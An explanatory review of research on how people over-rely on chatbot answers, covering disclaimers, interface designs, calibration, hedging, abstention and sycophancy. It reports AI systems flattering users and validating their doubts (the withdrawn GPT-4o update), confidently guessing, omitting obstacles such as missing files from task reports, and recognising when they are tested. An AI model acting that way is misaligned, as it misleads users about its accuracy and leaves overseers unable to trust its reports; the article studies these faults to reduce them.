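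The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. That reasoning could count against any company that relies on a notice such as "Check important info" for protection. But Air Canada did not rest its defence on a notice that the chatbot could err, so the case does not settle whether one would have helped. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

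Courts have been stricter with professionals who pass on a chatbot's errors. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* who had cited the invented case Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts treat such citations as a failure to verify, not as an excusable error by the tool. Lawyers therefore have a duty to check ChatGPT's output, whether or not it displays its notice.

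Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act mostly requires labels showing that AI is involved, not warnings that a chatbot's answers may be wrong. People must be able to know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and AI-generated content must be identifiable as such. Companies and others who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. Labels of this kind made almost no difference to persuasion in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, who point out that such labels can have other benefits, such as helping people choose what to read. Vicente and Matute explain that, for AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, other parts of the Act require human oversight and information about how reliable the system is.

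A company can also undermine its own disclaimer by advertising its product as reliable, which gives customers less reason to check the product's answers. In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. One of its targets was DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence and had to pay $193,000.

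## Interface designs that reduce misplaced reliance

ChatGPT's notice leaves users to work out which answers are wrong, but an interface can help. It can mark the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong, make the answer easier to check, or change how people decide whether to accept it. With several of these designs, people accept fewer wrong answers, but they often also reject right answers or take longer.

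### Marking what may be wrong

A language model assigns a probability to each word it produces, so an interface can colour the least probable words. Readers could then check those words and spend less time on the rest. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who answered eight hard medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, and half of those answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. Three of the four groups also saw the model's uncertainty, in different forms.

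| Uncertainty shown | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A diagram with a score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Red shading on uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading made people more likely to accept the model's answers overall, with no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

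Shading may fail because the probability of a word is not the probability that a claim is true. A model may split its probability between "usually" and "often", a choice that doesn't matter to the reader, yet put nearly all of it on the wrong dose. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring longer passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked any text that isn't highlighted. It also notes that methods based on how much a model's answers vary assign low uncertainty to a false claim that the model repeats every time. If the claim about the decongestant were false and the model repeated it every time, the man with the cold would see it unmarked.

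People who saw the diagram, however, searched the web on 25 percent of questions, compared with 34 percent for people who saw no uncertainty display, and opened fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that the diagram discouraged checking. But the diagram group searched 34 percent of the time when the answer was wrong and only 16 percent when it was right, so the searches they skipped may have been mostly unnecessary. They still accepted as many wrong answers as people without the diagram.

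Readers can sometimes notice an error without any special display, because the answer contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. One wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 70 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions had arisen by chance in three of the twelve questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often contradictions would lead people to reject right answers.

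Contradictions can also appear between answers. In a smaller study by the same team, ChatGPT gave one participant two dates for Tesla's first car, 2008 and then 2006. The participant noticed, asked more questions and reached the right answer. An interface could repeat a question automatically and show where the replies differ, but this too would miss an error that the model makes every time.

Another approach is to tell people where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions, tested by Cabrera and colleagues in 2023, improved both error detection and appropriate reliance. A description can be more useful than a general warning because people can still trust the system on other tasks. If ChatGPT were known to be poor at drug interactions, a note saying so would give the man a reason to call a pharmacist without making him doubt its recipes.

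Such descriptions are hard to keep up to date. Yazan and colleagues had planned to build their experiment from questions that earlier chatbots had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right. Without a good description, users have to guess which questions a chatbot is likely to get wrong. In that experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, so they avoided more of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers.

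An interface could also use a second AI to flag doubtful claims, but people would then have to judge whether the flags are right. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, tested AI verdicts on health news headlines. Accurate verdicts helped people tell true headlines from false ones, but people could not recognise wrong verdicts and were misled by them.

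### Links and explanations

Links and explanations had different effects in Kim and colleagues' experiment, though both seem to give readers a way to check an answer. Each participant saw eight answers from an AI system called Theta, four of them wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links, both or neither. Participants knew that Theta used technology similar to ChatGPT's, but not that half of its answers were wrong.

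| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them somewhat more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

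A link lets the reader compare a claim with something outside the chatbot, while an explanation comes from the same model as the answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations still reduced reliance on wrong answers, but only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. Anyone can see whether a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but checking a paragraph about blood vessels and decongestants requires some pharmacology.

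Links are of little use as a check unless people open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, while 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who saw links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, and most of their answers were still wrong.

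People may also prefer to check in their own way. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, some people always checked and others never did. Only about 1 percent of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from the chatbot's own links. Visiting more ordinary pages did not predict higher accuracy, but consulting another AI did, mainly when the first chatbot was right. This may be because the second one confirmed its answer.

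The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment were all real and relevant, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim. A broken link showed some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants that the AI had made a mistake, but an invented citation looks real to anyone who doesn't open it. Several people told Kim and colleagues that the mere presence of sources made an answer seem more credible. False citations could therefore increase misplaced reliance, which researchers could test by giving some participants real links and others invented ones.

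### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a quick judgement before it becomes a decision. Psychologists call such devices *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted them for AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

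The forcing designs required people to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to request it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In two standard designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Standard designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
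| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when the AI was right, people were right about 72 percent of the time under the standard designs and about 67 percent under the forcing designs. Because most of the AI's suggestions were right, this small loss nearly cancelled the larger gain in accuracy when the AI was wrong.

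Forcing designs don't always reduce errors, even when the advice is wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that people who enjoy such thinking benefited more, though both groups became better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

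Answering first also helps less when someone has no answer to give. A participant looking at a plate of food can compare rice with broccoli, but the man with the cold could only have guessed whether his tablets were safe with a decongestant. Writing "I don't know" before seeing the reply might still have reminded him that he had nothing to check it against.

### Three designs compared

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three designs on two tasks. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. After each first answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They could earn a small bonus for accuracy. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time, and the advice on the jars ranged from far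 too low to far too high.

A control group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. A fourth group saw advice that implied an answer without stating it. On the logic questions, this advice gave reasons for an option without naming it, and on the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation.

The table covers only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice was "good" if it was closer to the truth than the participant's own estimate, and any movement towards the advice counts.

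| Form of advice | Logic: switched to right advice | Logic: switched to wrong advice | Jars: moved towards good advice | Jars: moved towards bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. People also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though not significantly. With the reminder, they followed more right advice and less wrong advice. The reminder was the only design that significantly improved the ratio between the two, from 1.17 to 1.62.

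This is a surprisingly good result for a general disclaimer, but the evidence is weak. The experiment used only two logic questions, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. The improvement was also one of 36 comparisons in the paper's main results table, and with that many comparisons, a few would likely be "significant" by chance.

For the jars, implied answers made people less likely to move towards advice, whether it was good or bad. Bo and colleagues suggest that some participants didn't think doing the missing arithmetic was worth the effort. With highlighting, people were as likely as the control group to move towards good advice, but 30 percent adopted it almost completely, compared with 47 percent of the control group.

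No design significantly changed how well people did in the end. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36 to 46 percent after the advice. It would have reached 62 percent if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Participants became more confident after bad decisions about whether to use the advice than after good ones.

Everyone in this experiment had to answer first, which is also a forcing design. The results therefore show only what the other designs add for people who have already thought about a question.

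### How a useful design can lower accuracy

A design that halves the acceptance of wrong answers can still do harm if it also leads users to reject right ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, and its user accepts all 90 right answers and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. When she rejects an answer, she gives a different one of her own, which is right half of the time if the chatbot was wrong and always wrong if the chatbot was right. She ends with 91 right answers, 90 from the chatbot and one of her own.

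A new design makes her more suspicious. She accepts only 4 of the wrong answers, but also rejects 9 of the right ones. She now has 84 right answers, 81 from the chatbot and 3 of her own. The design would help her if the chatbot were right only half of the time and she still accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers.

| Invented example | Chatbot right on 90 of 100 | Chatbot right on 50 of 100 |
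|---|---|---|
| User's score without the design | 91 | 55 |
| User's score with the design | 84 | 60 |

In general, let *q* be the chatbot's accuracy, *w* the fall in the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, and *r* the fall in the share of right ones. Let *c* be the chance that she finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. The design raises her accuracy only if:

$$(1-q)\,w\,c > q\,r$$

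In the example, *w* is 0.4, *r* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.5, so the design helps only if the chatbot is right less than two-thirds of the time.

Many experiments use advice that is wrong half of the time, which favours designs that increase suspicion. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only links got about 53 percent of questions right, compared with 48 percent for those who saw only explanations. If the AI's advice had been right 90 percent of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, those who saw only explanations would have done better, at 72 percent compared with 69. People who saw both would have done best, at 74 percent.

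People can also get poor results from an accurate model for reasons that more suspicion would not fix. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that this gap can arise from how the person and the model interact.

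One wrong answer about medicines can do more harm than several rejected right ones, so total accuracy is not always the right goal. Users can also check an answer they reject instead of guessing. If the user in the example asked a pharmacist about each of the 15 answers she rejected, and the pharmacist was always right, she would end up with 96 right answers. A design that leads people to a reliable check is therefore more useful than one that only makes them doubt the chatbot.

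### Why people dislike these designs

A design that makes people stop and think requires effort on every answer but only occasionally prevents an error. If one answer in ten is wrong, a 30-second delay on each answer adds five minutes of waiting for every error it might catch, which is worthwhile for advice about medicines but not about recipes.

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment found the forcing designs more complex than the standard ones. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses the interface its users like best could therefore choose one that leaves them more exposed to errors. Bo and colleagues' participants likewise rated all three modified forms of advice as less helpful than plain advice. Those who saw highlighting also thought the advice was less accurate, although the words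 were the same.

People may also find ways around a design they dislike. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs with GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, one asked users to draft a reply before it gave its own, and one hid its text unless users held down four keys. Another showed its text for only 15 seconds at a time. Of the last two, one gave a single sentence per turn and the other answered only with questions.

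All six versions were more frustrating than an ordinary chatbot, and people took longer on average with each one than when they wrote without AI. One participant complained of having to supply 100 words to get 50 back. Another met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters. But people felt the writing was more their own, and those whose chatbot only asked questions later remembered about twice as much of what they had written. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people accepted fewer errors.

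An interface could use delays and extra questions only for subjects where a mistake is dangerous, so that users would meet them less often and could see the reason for them. It would then need to identify those subjects reliably, because users might assume that an answer given without a delay was safe.

There is little evidence on whether any of these designs would work in everyday use. Blanchard and colleagues found that field studies of chatbots offered by organisations are rare. The only study in their review that they label a field experiment involved management consultants and tested training rather than an interface. Even the 2026 experiments by Villavicencio and colleagues, Yazan and colleagues, and Chen and Gero used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are well behind the best current models. Their sessions lasted about an hour or less, too short to show whether people would keep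 using a design or learn to ignore it.

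## Training choices that change how much people rely on a model

An interface can mark an answer or delay it, but the wording comes from the model. Chatbots write confident and agreeable answers partly because of how developers train them, so different training might make their wrong answers less convincing. Most research on this measures only what models write, but a few experiments also measure whether people then make better use of the answers.

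### How raters' preferences shape a model

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. It then learns from examples of good replies. After that, many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, and a second program, called a *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher with the reward model. The chatbot therefore learns to produce whatever raters like, including qualities unrelated to accuracy. A rater who knows little about blood pressure can see that one reply is longer, more confident and kinder than another, but can't tell which one is right.

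Raters seem to dislike hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an open-source reward model on questions about capital cities, using replies that were only an opening phrase. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones (such as "I'm certain it's") 0.82, and hedged ones (such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's") −1.86. The replies named no city, so differences in accuracy can't explain the scores. In the human comparisons used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seem to have been avoiding doubt rather than favoring confidence. But these differences are small, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts because their answers were worse.

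Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 that were not trained on human feedback hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while versions that were trained on it did the opposite.

Raters can also favour agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Zhou and colleagues list text length among other features that can bias raters.

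### Tests that reward guessing

Some errors begin in pretraining, because many facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

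The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". But when DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues argue that such guessing persists because tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

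Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it will get about 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score if it declines 40 questions | Score if it guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Without a penalty, the model that guesses looks better, although it gives 30 more wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the instructions, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for giving it is:

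$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent, the same as in Marcoccia and colleagues' payments to their participants. A penalty of 3 corresponds to 75 percent, and 9 to 90 percent. Kalai and colleagues want to change the popular tests because a few new tests for hallucination would have little influence while many others reward guessing.

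The calculation proves that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't show how much this kind of scoring contributes to chatbots' overconfidence, which preference training also encourages. Better evidence comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), in which Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models with different rewards. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, training worsened the models' calibration.

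### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy was to have the model state a probability with each answer and to reward it for both accuracy and calibration. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the stated probability, the reward is:

$$c - (s-c)^2$$

The second term penalizes misplaced confidence, and the average penalty is smallest when the stated probability is the true one. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being right. If it states 90 percent, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it states 60 percent, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The model therefore gets a higher reward on average by stating its true chance of being right. In the experiment, this reward improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

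Chatbots mostly express confidence in words, so a developer has to decide which probabilities deserve a "probably", and readers have to understand the word in the same way. *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?* (2026) reports that language models put uncertainty into words differently from people. A model could therefore give well-calibrated numerical probabilities and still mislead readers with its wording. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) presents a training method aimed at this wording.

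Without special prompting, models still hedge too rarely to warn readers of most errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that models hedged only 24.7 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1 percent of their right ones. Of the answers they didn't hedge, 40.2 percent were wrong. When a question left out information they needed, such as which of several people it was about, only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the gap.

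### How people respond to hedges

The man with the cold might have called a pharmacist if ChatGPT had begun its reply with "I'm not sure, but". *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such phrases. In the experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

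| What people saw | Gave the AI's answer | Gave the right answer | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| Half with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| Half with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. First-person hedges did not make the system seem more human, but they made people less willing to use it, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. People without the AI did as well as any group that had it, mostly by searching the internet themselves.

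The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. In the first-person group, people's accuracy was lower with a hedge than without one when the AI was right (89.2 percent compared with 92.2) and higher when the AI was wrong (52.0 percent compared with 43.6). At these rates, random hedges would raise people's overall accuracy if the AI were wrong half of the time, but lower it if the AI were right more than about 74 percent of the time.

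Hedges that appear mainly on wrong answers would do better. For an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the same figures imply that hedges help only if they are more than about three times as common on wrong answers as on right ones. In *Wrong with Confidence*, they were 2.2 times as common. The threshold is a rough estimate from an exploratory analysis, and it assumes that people react to informative hedges as they did to random ones.

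People seem to take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, although a model may leave hedges out simply because raters disliked them. Zhou and colleagues had people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities with an AI agent called Marvin. Players gained a point for accepting a right answer, lost one for accepting a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up later. In a first test without feedback, 25 people saw only the beginning of Marvin's replies. They relied on Marvin nearly 90 percent of the time after either a confident opening or a plain one such as "The answer is", but only about 10 percent of the time after a hedge.

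Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds and learned the result after each one. In the first group, Marvin stated every right answer confidently and hedged every wrong one, and players made the right decision 97 percent of the time. In the second, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds and perfectly calibrated afterwards, and players were right in 86 percent of the later rounds. In the third, Marvin instead hedged five right answers early on, and players were right in 98 percent of the later rounds. The groups were small, and the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, but the results suggest that calibrated wording can greatly help people and that early overconfidence can reduce that benefit. Chatbot users seldom get such prompt feedback, and no current chatbot hedges as accurately as Marvin did.

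### When a model should decline

A model can also *abstain*, or decline to answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, it should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below the threshold, which should be higher where errors do more harm. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right might reasonably suggest a film title but should not approve a combination of medicines.

Among older models, larger ones were less likely to decline to answer. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* describes a 2024 study of three families of models, up to GPT-4. Larger models gave more right answers, but they also gave more wrong ones where smaller models had avoided the question. Volunteers who rated the answers typically mistook 10 to 40 percent of the wrong answers for right ones.

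Training can reverse this. In a post about Kalai and colleagues' paper, OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model was two percentage points less accurate but made nearly two-thirds fewer errors. It would still rank second on accuracy alone. It also left half of the questions unanswered, which might annoy users even if most of the missing answers would have been wrong.

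A model that declines to answer can withhold useful information, since even an unreliable answer can be better than a user's own guess. A hedged answer lets her use that information, but if she ignores the hedge, she may act on a mistake. If she can't check the answer and a mistake would be dangerous, the model should decline and tell her whom to ask.

There is much less evidence about how users are affected when a model declines to answer. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people gave invented answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", so if the model had declined, many of them would presumably have remained aware that they didn't know. Blanchard and colleagues report that telling people explicitly that no source data exist has changed how they use AI output, but doubt that an organisation's chatbot would volunteer this.

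### Measuring and reducing sycophancy

Researchers often measure sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion. If the model answers that the capital of France is Paris when asked neutrally, but accepts London when the user suggests it, the suggestion changed the answer. This method works for factual questions, but when someone asks for personal advice, the user may be right, so researchers must also judge whether the model should have agreed.

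They also have to separate agreement from warmth. *FIGS* (2026) does this with 50 pairs of replies to people seeking advice. Both replies in a pair open with the same warm sentence and give the same reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion the facts support and the other agrees with the user. A test that scores the two replies alike is measuring warmth rather than sycophancy.

Developers can reduce sycophancy with training examples in which the right answer doesn't depend on what the user believes, but the improvement can be small. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) included examples of firm disagreement when they trained a small Llama model. The share of test questions on which it didn't go along with the user's view rose from 3.7 to 9.6 percent. They also tried several prompts on GPT-4o mini, but even with the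 best one it gave the sycophantic answer 89 percent of the time.

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how training a model on users' approval can make it worse. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, the changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway.

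Cheng and colleagues found that people trust a flattering chatbot more, so a company that trains its model on users' approval should expect more flattery. A less sycophantic model could help where warnings about sycophancy failed, because it could present the other person's side of a user's quarrel.

### Warmth and accuracy

Developers also train chatbots to be friendly, and this may make them less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) prompted GPT-4o to make the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked them about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

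The warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. On standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, all but the smallest warm model did about as well as the originals, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the increase in errors.

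Any additional training can harm a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the test. This suggests that warmth caused the errors.

Shi and colleagues disagree. They trained three models on a larger set of such conversations and included a version that kept the original replies, with their tone unchanged. Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on warm ones, or more. DeepSeek-R1's score on school mathematics problems, for example, fell from 82 to 55 percent after training on the original replies, and to 59 percent after training on the warm ones. They attribute the drop to *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the long training conversations and the short test questions. When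 they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, even uniformly warm replies left most scores nearly unchanged.

In their own results, uniform warmth still lowered scores on one test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. After the better-matched training, the uniformly warm versions of all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower than the originals. Versions trained to be warm only where the topic called for it did better in every case, and one improved by 20 points. The test has only 125 questions, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

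The two papers also used different models. Ibrahim and colleagues gave cold training only to their larger models, while at least two of Shi and colleagues' three models were small, and any extra training may harm small models more. The original replies also came from an older version of ChatGPT, and the models could have learned its mistakes. Both mismatched training data and indiscriminate warmth may therefore do harm. However, warmth does not have to make a model less safe. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that made every model it tested both warmer and safer, with a modest loss of broad knowledge.

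None of these studies measured whether people relied more on the warm models' wrong answers. Since a chatbot's warmth affects trust much less than its apparent competence does, warmth training may do more harm by increasing the number of errors than by making each error more persuasive.

### What developers ask of their models

The largest developers have written rules against many of these faults. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to admit when it doesn't know something and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. But it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, since someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in writing it. It compares healthy trust in AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia,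 which is appropriate if the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it weren't.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The versions it published in 2025 rank the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' proposal, but a ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which determines how sure a model should be before it answers. OpenAI also uses the Model Spec to instruct models not to be sycophantic, and a section it added in October 2025 discourages emotional reliance on the assistant at the expense of users' relationships with other people.

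These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Evidence of what the models do comes from *system cards*, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests, and it is mixed. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, substantially reduced these omissions.

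Users can't easily tell when an AI's report leaves out something it failed to do. Suppose a woman asks an AI to compare three insurance quotes, and one of the files won't open. If the AI compares the other two and recommends the cheaper one, every sentence in its report may be true, but she may never learn that the third quote was left out. Calibrated wording would not help her, because the report contains no doubtful claim to hedge. Developers therefore have to train and test for complete reporting separately from calibration.

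OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in its change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advises considering the test results alongside the remaining failures and evidence that the model can recognise when it is being tested.

### More accurate models and rarer errors

Someone might object that this will matter little as models improve, since people are right to rely on an accurate source. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published hallucination rates of 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI briefly changed the figures to 9.4 and 2 percent, then restored them.

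If these rates applied to a user's own questions, the older model would get 122 out of 1,000 answers wrong and the newer one 42. Even if she noticed none of the newer model's errors, she would have to catch about two-thirds of the older model's to do as well with it. That is unlikely, given that Shaw and Nave's participants overruled only about a fifth of faulty answers. For the same questions, greater accuracy is therefore likely to outweigh a loss of vigilance.

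But she may ask the newer model more questions, or different ones. If she asked three times as many, she would meet slightly more errors, and each error could do more harm if she moved from recipes to medicines. She would also have less chance to learn where the model fails. The chance of seeing no errors in 20 answers is 42 percent with the newer model, compared with 7 percent with the older one. The remaining errors may also be on difficult subjects, where she is least able to notice them.

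Hedging well is also harder when a model makes fewer errors. At the rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a model that is right 95.8 percent of the time would have to hedge wrong answers about eight times as often as right ones before its hedges improved people's accuracy. So as models become more accurate, they need to get better at identifying which of their answers are doubtful.
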